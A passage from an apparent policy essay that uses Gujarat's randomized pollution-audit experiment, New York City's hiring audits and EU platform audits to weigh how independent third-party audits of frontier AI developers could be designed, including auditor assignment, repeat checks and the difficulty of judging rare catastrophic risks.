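This seems to be because the dirtiest plants cleaned up while the others changed little. Gujarat's regulator was far more likely to threaten closure or cut off the power when a plant exceeded a limit tenfold than when it was slightly over, so accurate reports mattered most to the worst polluters. The average effect depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the most extreme readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to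 think those readings were genuine.

They tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, but call these numbers "far from definitive". They also warn that the results might weaken over time, for example if the engineers began colluding with the auditors.

### What seems to make audits work

| | New York City | EU platforms | Gujarat's new system |
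|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | A formula without a pass mark | Clear for some duties, vague for systemic risk | Numerical limits |
| Can companies avoid the audit? | Easily, by deciding the law doesn't apply | Hardly, because the Commission designates them | Sometimes; about 30% of plants filed no audit |
| Who chooses and pays the auditor? | The employer | The platform | The researchers, from a central pool |
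| Routine checks on auditors | None | No repeat audits | Repeat measurements of 20% of readings |
| Does the regulator act? | Rarely | Yes, but slowly, and mostly on other evidence | Yes, mainly against the worst polluters |

Three cases can't show how much each condition contributes, and even the Gujarat experiment tested its four parts together. Auditors' pollution readings jumped when the bonus began, which is some separate evidence that it had an effect, but other things could have changed at the same time.

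Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could accept a higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain profitable even with repeat measurements. Likewise, pooling fees for AI auditors would probably do little if developers still chose who audited them. The old Gujarat system already required auditors to rotate, so rotation alone is evidently not enough.

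### Does this carry over to frontier models?

New York's problem with scope should be the easiest to avoid. There are few frontier developers, and officials can check whether a company has trained a model above a computing threshold. An official with a list of a dozen names would notice a missing audit without waiting for a complaint. Frontier developers would still have an incentive to hide bad results, since they also have to worry about lawsuits. Sending the full report directly to a regulator would help, because the developer couldn't withhold it.

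The criteria are a much bigger obstacle. In Gujarat, two competent engineers who measured the same chimney a few days apart should have got similar answers, so a large gap suggested that somebody had cheated or been careless. But if two competent evaluators disagree about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, both may be honest. The DSA audits are probably a better guide than Gujarat, and they suggest that auditors paid by developers would give firm verdicts on whether a company filed its reports on time but only mild comments on whether it had understood its risks. This is close to the "checkbox exercise" that Brundage and colleagues want frontier audits to avoid.

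Parts of a frontier audit can be repeated, though. A second auditor could rerun a sample of the 2,000 refusal tests from the earlier chatbot example, recheck who can copy the weights, or draw a new sample of release records. A bonus for accuracy would also be feasible for these parts, but it would be a bad idea for judgements about catastrophic risk, because nobody knows the right answer and auditors would be paid for agreeing with each other.

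Audits are also harder to evaluate when the harms they are meant to prevent are rare. Factories pollute every day, so the researchers could measure whether better audits led to cleaner water. Suppose that each of six AI developers has a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster, and that audits halve that chance. Over ten years, the expected number of disasters falls from 0.6 to 0.3. That would be a very large benefit, but the most likely number of disasters is zero in both cases, so a decade of experience couldn't show whether the audits had worked. Regulators would have to judge them by intermediate results, such as how many false claims auditors caught and whether developers fixed the weaknesses they reported.

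Assigning auditors at random would also be harder for frontier AI, which has only a handful of suitable groups. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and more of them wanted to take part than the researchers could use. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs, which would suit frontier developers. A regulator could start by choosing at random among the two or three groups without a conflict of interest. Since there would be so few audits, it could also start by repeating part of every audit instead of repeating a fifth of the audits.
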